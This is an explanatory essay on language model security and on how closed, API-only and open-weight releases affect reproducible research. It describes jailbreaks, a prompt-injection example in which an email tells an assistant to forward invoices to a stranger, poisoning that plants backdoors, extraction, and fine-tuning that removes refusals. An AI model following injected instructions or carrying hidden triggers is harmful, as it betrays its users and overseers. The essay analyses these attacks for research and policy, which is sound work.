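# Industry, Academia and Language Model Security: How Closed Releases Affect Reproducible Research

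## Language model security and the ways a model can be released

Language model security is the study of how people attack language models and the products that use them, and how to defend against those attacks. The field borrows its vocabulary from computer security and much of its method from machine learning. A handful of companies build the strongest models, while many of the people who look for flaws in them work elsewhere, often at universities. Some developers publish everything, including the training data, while others only let outsiders type text into a web page and read the model's replies. How a model is released affects which experiments outsiders can run and whether anyone else can later check the results.

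### Models, weights and APIs

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. To write a reply, the software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation depends on numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model a very large collection of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Further training on a smaller set of examples, known as fine-tuning, then shapes the model's behavior, including which requests it refuses. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion.

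Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model, inspect its internals and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. That service may be a chat page or an API, a programming interface through which an outsider's software sends text to the hosted model and receives its output. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov, Frieder and colleagues, 2024) treats this arrangement as a distinct paradigm and argues that it hinders evaluation and testing of the models.

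A chat page adds a complication because its replies come from a whole product, not just the model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, list what else the product may include: hidden instructions that the company places before the user's text, filters, web search, and stored information about the user. When the product turns down a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. A developer's safeguards consist of refusal training, filters and monitoring for misuse.

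In security research, black-box access to a model covers only its inputs and outputs, while white-box access also covers its weights and its internal activity as it runs.

### Four security problems

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its developer meant it to refuse. For example, someone asks a chatbot for a fraudulent email, gets a refusal, rewords the request and gets the email. The attacker here is the user, who needs only the chat page.

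In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. For example, an assistant program might read a person's incoming email to summarize it, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the latest invoices to a stranger. The injection works if the model follows that instruction as though the user had written it, and the user may never notice.

Poisoned training data harms a model while it is still learning. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives Microsoft's chatbot Tay as the standard example. Tay based its replies on its exchanges with Twitter users. After a group of them fed it offensive phrases, it began to post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it down. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. A few hundred malicious documents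 in the training data can be enough, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, and defending against them takes far more work than adding them.

The fourth problem is extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's output to recover something the developer did not release. This may be training data, such as a private person's telephone number, or a detail of the model itself. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, mentions that outsiders used a testing tool from EleutherAI, a decentralized research collective, to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API. They needed only ordinary API access.

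Researchers usually express the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim in a test. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that prompt injections had become less successful over time, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only about 7 percent per attempt would produce that result, since 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but a defense can still look strong in a single-attempt test and weak against an attacker who keeps trying.

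### Reproducibility, and whether a finding holds elsewhere

A study is reproducible if other people who repeat it on the same model get the same result. Suppose a group reports that 60 percent of its test jailbreaks succeed against one snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a hosted model, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06). If a second group runs the same inputs against the same snapshot and also gets about 60 percent, it has reproduced the finding. If it then gets 15 percent on another company's model, the original finding still stands. The lower rate is evidence about whether the weakness extends to other models, which is a separate question.

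Michaelov and colleagues describe research as ranging from the expectation that a later run of the same model will behave comparably to broad claims about language models in general. A result may be perfectly reproducible but concern only a quirk of one product. A weakness may also appear in every model tested even though nobody can repeat the first experiment, because the company has retired the model snapshot it used.

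The access that security researchers need depends on what they want to show. One well-documented success is enough to prove that a flaw exists, and Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for existence proofs of this kind. Measuring how often an attack works, or comparing two models, requires fixed model versions. Explaining an attack from the model's internal workings requires the weights.

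### The range of release

Irene Solaiman worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI and later moved to Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. Her 2023 paper sorts releases into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Only the developer can study a fully closed system. A staged release moves a model toward openness over months. The other four levels describe how much access outsiders have. Some APIs also offer fine-tuning, which Solaiman does not treat as a separate level. It has its own row here because it greatly changes what a security researcher can do. The last column gives an example question for each step.

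| Step | What a researcher can observe or change | A security question this makes answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | Sees the text the whole product returns; changes only the text that goes in | Can an ordinary user get this product to give output it should refuse? |
| API | Can send many inputs automatically; depending on the provider, can choose a dated snapshot, adjust how the service picks tokens and see token probabilities | What share of a fixed set of attacks succeeds against a named snapshot? |
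| API with fine-tuning | Can also change the model's behavior by training it on new examples, without seeing the weights | Does refusal training survive when a customer trains the model further? |
| Downloadable weights | Sees the weights and internal activity, can alter any part, and can keep a fixed copy | Does a defense hold against an attacker who can inspect and modify the model? |
| Full release with data and code | Can also search the training data and, with enough computing power, repeat the training | Which documents in the training data caused a particular backdoor? |

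For questions about the model itself, each step down the table allows experiments that the step above it rules out. But downloading a model's weights tells a researcher nothing about the filters a company runs around its own hosted copy, so anyone who wants to know whether the product on sale is safe has to test that product.

The third row shows most clearly why the details of an API matter. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning overrode safeguards even in closed models, and even when the person training the model meant no harm. Nobody could have studied this in a closed model without a fine-tuning service, and such services are becoming scarcer. OpenAI states on its deprecations page that in May 2026 it stopped letting organizations new to fine-tuning start training jobs, and that existing customers will lose the ability on January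 6, 2027. The software vendor Tessl reports that Google still offers managed fine-tuning for Gemini models, and that customers can fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon.

Downloadable weights give researchers, and everyone else, the most freedom short of a full release. Solaiman observes that users can weaken or switch off a downloaded model's safety controls and that developers have trouble tracking misuse. With an API, the developer can monitor users, limit how fast they send requests and cut them off. This trade-off between users' freedom and developers' control is central to arguments about release. A university group may also be unable to afford to run a model that it is free to download. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that running the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own hardware takes at least eight high-end processors costing about $200,000, or around $300,000 at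 the model's original numerical precision, excluding the servers. Renting machines lowers the entry cost, and smaller models can run on a personal computer.

How much access a developer gives is also largely separate from who gets it. A full release is public by definition, but a developer can offer any other level of access either to everyone or only to chosen people, and Solaiman calls restricting it to chosen people gating. Gating works fairly well for a hosted model, because the developer can revoke an account, but it is unreliable for weights, which people can copy and pass on. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

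### From GPT-2 to vetted access

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. The company worried that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

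Between releases, four academic partners got early access, some under a legal agreement and some through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect the model's writing. By the last release, OpenAI's staff had seen people discuss misuse but had found little evidence of it. They had relied largely on monitoring public forums, which Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged in their 2019 paper could miss a skilled criminal group or a government.

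Delaying the release could keep GPT-2 from others for only a limited time. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had rebuilt it independently, and the Brown group published its model, partly to demonstrate that others could do the same. *Release Strategies* concludes that secrecy no longer made sense once OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller versions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that the first release did not include the training datasets, and in Solaiman's scheme GPT-2 now counts as downloadable but not fully open.

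OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3. In June 2020 it gave selected users access to the model through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice: the income would pay for research, few organizations could afford to run such a large model, and the company could respond to misuse of an API but could not take back a published model. Researchers could apply to an academic access program. By September 2020 the program had tens of thousands of applicants and places for what the company called "a very limited number of researchers".

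OpenAI described GPT-3 at length in a research paper, so readers could learn much about how it was built even though they could not download the model. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4, released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives test results and discusses risks, but omits the model's architecture and size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. It said it would share further technical details with third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) finds that documentation for later models is scattered across launch posts, product pages and system cards (a developer's own accounts of a model's risks and tests).

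Only part of the industry followed GPT toward closed releases. Solaiman's survey found that, from 2018 to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to stay closed. Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others later published the weights of large models, and by November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Outside security researchers can therefore fully examine models that are not far behind the ones companies sell.

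In 2026 developers began to restrict access to some models because of what the models could do to other software. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, only to organizations on an allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a comparable program for vetted defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a release by that name, also limited to vetted users, that has the same underlying model as the more widely available Claude Fable 5.2 but different safeguards. Both companies designed these programs mainly for people who use a model to protect other systems, rather than for people who examine the model itself for weaknesses.

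### Who does the research

Developers have the deepest access because they hold the weights, the data and the records of how users behave. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI brought in specialists from various fields to try to provoke harmful behavior. Anthropic has a standing group for this work, which its *Claude Project Glasswing* calls the Frontier Red Team. A red team attacks its own organization's systems to find flaws before others do. Developers also decide how much of their findings to publish.

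University researchers work with models at every level of access, from chat pages to fully released models. They have a reason to choose closed models despite the obstacles: those are the products people use. Michaelov and colleagues cite surveys showing that the use of closed models in research is common and in many cases growing, and they know of almost no guidance from journals or conferences on when closed models are a sound choice.

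Governments have set up their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* identifies as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Security firms such as Cisco, SentinelOne and Snyk took part in OpenAI's 2026 program as partners who use the models to protect their customers' systems.

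Independent testers are the most mixed group, including collectives like EleutherAI, students who rebuild a model to see whether they can, and people who come across a flaw while using a product. Without an agreement with the developer, they have the same access to a closed model as any customer, through a chat page or an API account that the company can slow down or block.

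## Three views on who should be able to examine a model

The argument over access to language models is about how much of a model outsiders need to see and who chooses those outsiders. Few people in the argument believe that a developer can find every flaw in its own model. OpenAI (2024) acknowledged this limit in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that had asked for views on models with widely available weights. The company repeated its earlier statement that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", since nobody can foresee every way that people will use or abuse a model.

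Some researchers hold that security work needs weights that anyone can download. The developers of the strongest models want to keep their weights private and control how people use the models. Other researchers would leave the weights with the company but give selected outsiders deep access, or protect anyone who tests in good faith from lawsuits and suspended accounts. Several of the best-known defenders of these views accept part of another.

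### Why developers need outside testers

A company's test team is small next to the public that will use the model, and it tends to look for attacks it already has in mind. Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, in a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, point out that outside testers have found many flaws in models already on sale. Some of those flaws involve languages with little training text, and a team that writes its tests in English could easily miss them.

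Outsiders are also independent of the seller. A developer that finds a serious flaw in its product has to weigh publishing it against sales, reputation and the cost of a fix. Academic researchers have incentives too (a dramatic attack makes a better paper), but they don't lose customers when they report a flaw.

Publication matters because different developers make similar mistakes. A company that repairs a flaw quietly protects only its own customers. If a researcher publishes a test for the flaw, other developers can run it on their own models, and critics can dispute the result. Companies and government institutes also need to hire people who can attack and defend models, and many of those people learn how as graduate students, using whatever models they can get.

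### The case for open weights

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, base their argument on reproducibility. They wrote *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* for AI Snake Oil in March 2023, when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its code-writing model Codex. If a second team repeats an experiment on a newer model and gets a different answer, it can't tell whether the first paper was wrong or the newer model behaves differently. Only the exact model from the original experiment can settle this, and with a closed model the company decides how long that model exists. OpenAI's offer to keep Codex available to approved researchers did not satisfy Kapoor and Narayanan, because the company would still pick the researchers and set the end date.

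Kapoor and Narayanan describe language models as privately owned research infrastructure. Many projects now start from an existing model, which its owner can change or remove without consulting the people who depend on it. They recommend open models such as BLOOM, partly because researchers who can download a model don't have to pay to train one. But they say open release involves many other considerations, and they don't argue that every developer should publish its weights.

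Anna Rogers, who studies natural language processing, made a more combative argument in a post that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in April 2023. She objected that researchers were starting to use closed models such as GPT-4 as baselines, the standard models against which papers compare their own methods. BERT, a Google model that anyone could download, had filled that role for years. According to Willison (2023), in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Rogers proposed that nobody should have to use a baseline that is not open and reasonably reproducible. Under this rule, a reviewer could not reject a security paper merely because it did not test a new defense on GPT-4.

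That rule is modest, since researchers can still test closed models. Rogers also claimed that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". This is harder to defend in security research, where one documented jailbreak is enough to prove that a product has a flaw. Her objection is much stronger against a paper that reports one closed model as 12 percent safer than another and gives readers no way to check.

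Nathan Lambert is a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes the open Olmo models. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he objects to the idea that a few companies will mediate all major discoveries because they have the best models and the most computing power. He argues that a claim becomes accepted science after many independent people have evaluated it, so a field can't advance inside one organization.

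Lambert applied this to security in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he considers it untenable for the world to rely on a single private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. He adds that open models of nearly the same ability make it easier for outsiders to assess the danger, and that they could help with defense if organizations can fine-tune them to strengthen their own software.

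Lambert estimates that open models reproduce a closed model's capability after 6 to 18 months, and he welcomes the delay as a balance between safety and a useful open ecosystem. He also accepts that releasing weights may become "morally grey" above some level of hacking ability. In an interview with Turing Post, he said that open models would never catch up with closed ones but would drive the next ten years of AI research. His position therefore depends on researchers being able to learn about the leading closed models by studying somewhat weaker open ones.

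It also depends on a supply of good open models, and in 2026 the largest came from Chinese companies. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, says losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". A ban would not delete the copies researchers had already downloaded, but universities might have to stop using them.

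### Does secrecy make a model safer?

The broadest recent defense of open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it. The letter warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It argues that open weights let many teams find and repair weaknesses, citing the history of open-source software as proof that transparency can be more secure than obscurity.

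In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, wrote in an article on military ciphers that a cipher system should stay secure even after it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short secret that the users can change at will, needs protection. Kerckhoffs's principle is practical because armies lose equipment, people talk, and replacing a whole system is slow and expensive. Cryptographers later concluded from it that if a design doesn't need to be secret, its makers may as well publish it and let strangers try to break it.

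Kerckhoffs's principle is awkward to apply to a language model, because nothing in the model works like a key. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret, but a key should also be easy to change, and a developer whose weights leak can't make the stolen copy useless by training a new model. If the weights instead count as part of the design, refusal training fails the principle, because someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Supporters of open weights can fairly say that a safeguard this dependent on secrecy is weak, and developers can fairly answer that this is a reason not to publish a dangerous model until somebody invents a better safeguard.

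Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy knows the system, which does not require them to publish anything. A company could follow his advice by letting its own red team, or trusted outsiders, attack a model with full access to the weights, and by treating any defense that fails under those conditions as broken.

The comparison with open-source software works better for attacks that harm a model's users than for attacks the users carry out themselves. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because the flaw endangers them. A company that runs an email assistant on an open-weight model has the same reason to install a version that resists prompt injection. But people who want a model's help with fraud benefit from the flaw they exploit, and they can keep the old copy for as long as it is useful.

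Repairing a model can also cost more than repairing open-source software. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, notes that open-source software relies on contributed labor, whereas training a model also takes a great deal of hardware and energy, and in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) asks who will pay for it. A volunteer can often fix a software bug in an evening but can rarely afford to retrain a large model to remove a weakness, though fine-tuning may partly fix it. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, likewise says that open-weight models share some of the benefits of open-source software but stresses that the two differ in important ways.

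The principle is a good reason to test safeguards under the assumption that attackers know everything, and to publish how those safeguards work, but it is a much weaker reason to publish the weights of every model.

### The case for restricting the strongest models

The developers' main argument is that publishing a model's weights is permanent. OpenAI makes this argument most plainly in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models. The company says that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around refusals or to make them more harmful, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. It released them anyway, after fine-tuning the larger one as an attacker might and concluding that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI therefore objects to publishing models above a certain level of danger,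 and the decision to publish depends on who measures that level and how well.

The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use, cut off users, adjust a filter overnight or take the model down. In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI describes how it worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI argues that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own machines, and the company would never have seen them.

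The example shows that monitoring can catch determined attackers, but not how much harm the company prevented, because a group that loses its account can open another or switch to a different model. Hosted models are also less secure than the argument sometimes implies. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, points out that people got unauthorized access to Claude Mythos while Anthropic was limiting it to a small private test, and that users continue to jailbreak hosted models. He grants that an API should in principle be safer but thinks companies have yet to demonstrate it. Artzi agrees that refusal mechanisms are not foolproof but still finds the security argument reasonable, because locking a pistol in a cabinet, even with a poor lock, is different from leaving it on the table.

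Restricting a model can also give defenders time to fix software flaws. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners in April 2026, it said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company predicted that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. The partners were to find and repair flaws before that happened. OpenAI's comment to the NTIA had compared this kind of delay to coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher holds back a flaw while defenders fix it. Both companies expect the capability to reach everyone eventually. On this point, they disagree less with Lambert, who welcomes a gap of 6 to 18 months, than the tone of the debate suggests.

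Neither company argues that all models should be closed. OpenAI acknowledges that open weights make it easier for academics to study a model's internals. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), published three days after the industry letter, chief executive Dario Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights.

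Amodei disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while vaccines and other defenses take years to deploy. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says those tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous.

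This kind of testing would put some pressure on developers, but it covers only part of language model security. Amodei names cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means that a model pursues the aims its developers intended). Testing whether a model can help build a weapon shows little about how well an assistant resists prompt injection. Someone still has to study the everyday failures of ordinary products, and restriction alone doesn't provide the people or the access to do it.

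### The dispute over commercial motive

Companies that sell access to closed models earn more if customers can't get something comparable for free. When OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API in 2020, it gave income as one of its reasons. Critics claim that business interests also drive the safety argument. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns that scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture. By this he means rules that aim at safety but end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

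Lambert brings the same charge against Anthropic over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distilling its models on an industrial scale. Lambert replies that Anthropic has published little technical evidence and would gain considerably if the US government banned the companies it accuses. He also argues that if Anthropic's models are as powerful as it claims, it should be able to secure its own API, and that if it can't, it should not offer a truly dangerous capability through one. In June 2026 he saw another sign of commercial motive in a hidden safeguard that made Claude Fable 5 less useful for building rival language models. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he calls such tactics "market entrenchment", though he later credited Anthropic with replacing the safeguard quickly.

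Gary Marcus, a writer and longtime critic of the industry, is suspicious of the timing. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he recalls that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it described Mythos as too dangerous to release, and that the company then added guardrails and sold it to anyone who would pay. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) puts the interval at less than three months. But the timing would have been the same if the company had been sincere and had spent those months building the guardrails. Anthropic also kept a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

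Amodei answers the charge by arguing that a ban on the use of Chinese models by American businesses would shield Anthropic from competition but do nothing about misuse, because the attackers he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. According to Axios, Anthropic has also backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that fail to comply. A company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to support such a bill. But Anthropic also favors tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, both of which would hold back its competitors.

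The other side also has interests. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that people use to run open models, and Nvidia makes the chips. All three signed the July letter, and OpenAI, which also publishes some weights, added its name later. Artzi accuses nearly everyone involved of opportunism, including academics like himself, for whom open models are "a lifeline". He discloses that he works for Google DeepMind, says he writes only as a Cornell professor, and deliberately leaves Google out of his discussion. Lambert's employer builds open models.

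If every party has something to gain, their motives can't settle who is right, but they do help show which claims need checking. Anyone can verify that published weights can't be recalled, regardless of who says so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit with no model on the market, also told the NTIA that releasing weights is irreversible and warned that anyone can then use them, however malicious or careless. But outsiders can't test a developer's claims about what its restricted model can do, and the developer may profit if people believe them.

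### The case for controlled access

Controlled access is meant to allow independent checks of a model without publishing it. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) recommends "minimally sufficient access", meaning that a developer should start from the research question and provide whatever it requires through a secure service, while keeping the weights. Toby Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" and defined it as a controlled interaction that stops users from doing harm with a system and from altering or copying it to escape the controls.

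Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what researchers need. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 studied models to which their authors had internal access, compared with only one of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the academic papers used open models, five used an API and two combined several kinds of access. These proportions don't necessarily represent the whole field, because the sample began with publications from five AI organizations and then added papers that cited those publications. Only seven papers concerned robustness, the category closest to language model security. These seven used token probabilities and fine-tuning more often than papers on evaluation or on the inner workings of models did.

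In the interviews, seven researchers, all primarily at universities, said that access could decide whether a project happened at all. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior, but the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Seven of the twelve interviewees brought up abilities that appear only in large models. One described the best downloadable models of the time as perhaps just good enough for studying such abilities, but still far behind the leading closed ones. Open models have improved greatly since 2023, so that example is dated, but the argument about access still applies whenever a behavior appears first in a closed model.

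Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they were using. This can invalidate a paper's conclusions even when its measurements are correct. Bucknall and Trager cite an author who explained a model's behavior by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback. After publication, credible sources told the author that this assumption was false, so the explanation no longer held. A line of accurate documentation would have prevented the mistake, whereas more API calls would not have.

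Bucknall and Trager therefore propose a research API, open to sufficiently trusted people with relevant projects. It would offer:

- information about the model's size, training data and fine-tuning, and confirmation of which model is answering
- token probabilities and a choice of methods for picking tokens
- stable versions that remain available after newer models come out
- fine-tuning, with details of the method
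- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

None of this includes downloading the weights. Research on a model's internal workings would need more access, and Bucknall and Trager expect developers to face more pressure to provide it if the methods mature. Many evaluations only require sending the model large numbers of inputs, but one doctoral student said that even this becomes expensive when a study needs enough samples for statistical significance.

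Longpre and colleagues focus more on the penalties researchers can face for testing a model than on how much of it they can see. In the Knight First Amendment Institute post, they observe that the terms of service of several leading companies prohibit much of the testing that finds flaws. A company may suspend a tester's account, often without a formal appeal, or even sue. Although criminals ignore these terms, careful researchers obey them or worry about losing an account they need for the rest of their work, so the terms discourage the people most likely to report a problem.

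Their remedy is a safe harbor in which a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to close their accounts. Some companies already protected research into traditional security problems such as account theft, but seldom research into a model's harmful output. Researchers would not need advance permission to be covered by the promise not to sue, but they would have to justify their conduct afterwards if someone challenged it. OpenAI widened its protections to include research on model vulnerabilities after it saw an early draft of the proposal, which suggests that outside pressure can work.

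The weak point of controlled access is how examiners are selected. When a company runs the program, it chooses its own examiners and can favor people it already trusts or questions it expects its model to handle well. This need not be deliberate, since an applicant who has embarrassed the company before may look like a risk. Longpre and colleagues write that only a small group picked by the companies was legally authorized to test deployed models, and that access programs did not respond to other researchers.

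OpenAI's recent programs illustrate the difficulty, although they were designed for people defending systems other than the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) admits that restrictions have created friction for good-faith work, because a request to find weaknesses in code may come from its owner or from an attacker. The company's solution is to check who is asking and reserve the most permissive models for an invitation-only group. Two months later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants, among them Bank of America, Cisco and Nvidia, and four security companies that had received grants. The list includes no university. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to an American and a British government institute to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. They are the only participants whose stated task was to examine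 the model itself.

Some proposals would reduce the company's control over who can examine its model. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent third parties review applications or disputed suspensions. They also propose a legal safe harbor that would not require researchers to be selected in advance, but it would protect only people who test what they can already access. Somebody would still have to decide who gets the deeper access that Bucknall and Trager describe. In his comments on Fable 5, Lambert asks for a program that gives academics and nonprofit researchers the model without its safeguards, and he says they have "no reason to not get access". Identity checks can confirm where people work, but they can't show what those people will do with the model or who else might get into their accounts.

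### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power a private company should have over a science, but much of it depends on facts that researchers can investigate.

Who should be able to examine a model depends partly on how badly closed models damage reproducibility. Kapoor, Narayanan and Rogers have a strong case if experiments on hosted models regularly become impossible to repeat. But if the failures come mostly from papers that don't record which version they tested, better reporting and longer-lived snapshots would solve much of the problem without releasing weights.

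If weaknesses found in open models usually transfer to closed ones, researchers can learn a great deal about commercial products from models they can download, and deep access to the closed models matters less. But attackers can also use an open model as a surrogate to prepare an attack on a closed one. If weaknesses seldom transfer, open models are a poorer guide for both groups, and someone has to examine the closed models directly.

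Independence is harder to measure. A researcher working under an agreement with a developer may see things that no outsider can, but may also need the company's approval to publish them. Useful evidence would include how often such partnerships produce results that embarrass the company, and whether the company acts on them.

Dependable access matters most to anyone planning a project that takes years, such as a doctorate. Controlled access is a real alternative to open weights only if the company keeps it running long enough for researchers to finish their experiments and others to check them. Researchers can keep using a model stored on their own disks, though it may fall behind the products people use.

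The final issue is marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. In a July 2024 report, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep monitoring the marginal risk, according to the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Models have become far more capable since then. Lambert, who opposes a ban, wrote in 2026 that the threat to computer networks was much more tangible than the mostly hypothetical dangers people had feared from GPT-4.

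## How much reproducibility is lost when a model is closed

To repeat an experiment on a language model, a team needs the same model, inputs, settings and scoring rules as the original researchers. The researchers can publish all of these except a closed model, which only its developer can supply. If the repeat fails, the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model, or the researchers may have recorded too little about what they did. With open weights, a team can keep using the same model whatever the developer later does, but it still can't repeat the experiment if the researchers never published their test data.

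### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems that limit what researchers can conclude from a closed model: versioning, credit assignment and information restriction. They use "closed model" to mean a service that takes in text and returns text, such as ChatGPT in a browser. They argue that the extra controls in an API rarely remove the problems.

The name of a closed model can refer to different systems on different days. ChatGPT changes regularly, sometimes without an announcement, and a change may not reach every user at once. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI offered three dated versions of GPT-4o through its API, and the default could change with each new one. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two people may see different behavior at the same time. Even a fixed version runs on hardware and software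 that affect its output, and companies rarely disclose those details. Once a company retires a version, nobody outside it can repeat the studies that used that version.

Credit assignment is the difficulty of separating a model's behavior from the effects of the filters and other parts of the product around it, and it undermines comparisons. Suppose a set of jailbreaks succeeds 20 percent of the time on one company's chatbot and 5 percent of the time on another's. The company with the lower rate may have trained its model to refuse more reliably, or it may have put a better filter around a weaker model. Another developer would need to know which to copy the success. Hidden instructions can also change the results, since models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and Anthropic is one of the few companies that publish any of theirs. The method of picking tokens also affects results,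 and Michaelov and colleagues note that the main APIs don't offer fully deterministic output. The same input can therefore produce different replies even when nothing has changed.

They see no reliable way for outsiders to separate a model from the product around it. A company could make this possible by hosting the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting users control the other components. If it does neither, researchers can still test the product as a whole, as long as its version stays fixed. They can report how often attacks succeed and which product resists them best, provided they don't claim to know why. These results may be all a customer needs to choose between two chatbots.

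Information restriction means that researchers can't see data missing from the output text, such as how probable each token was. A refusal that had a 99 percent chance of appearing looks the same as one that had a 55 percent chance. A researcher with the weights can compute these probabilities directly, but one with only an API may have to send the same input hundreds of times to estimate them. Asking the model how confident it was can't replace this measurement, because a model has no direct access to its own output probabilities. Turning a probability test into a question also changes the task and tends to favor large, heavily fine-tuned models, so it may make closed models look better than they are.

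Some APIs return probabilities for the text the model produced, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that returns them for tokens the researcher chooses. In this respect, researchers could measure more on a leading closed model in 2021 than they can now. The table below gives Michaelov and colleagues' verdicts on different research aims, alongside examples from security.

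| Research aim | Example from security | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that something can happen | Show that one jailbreak worked | Yes | Yes |
| Generate answers that people can check | Have a model suggest software flaws, then confirm them | Yes | Yes |
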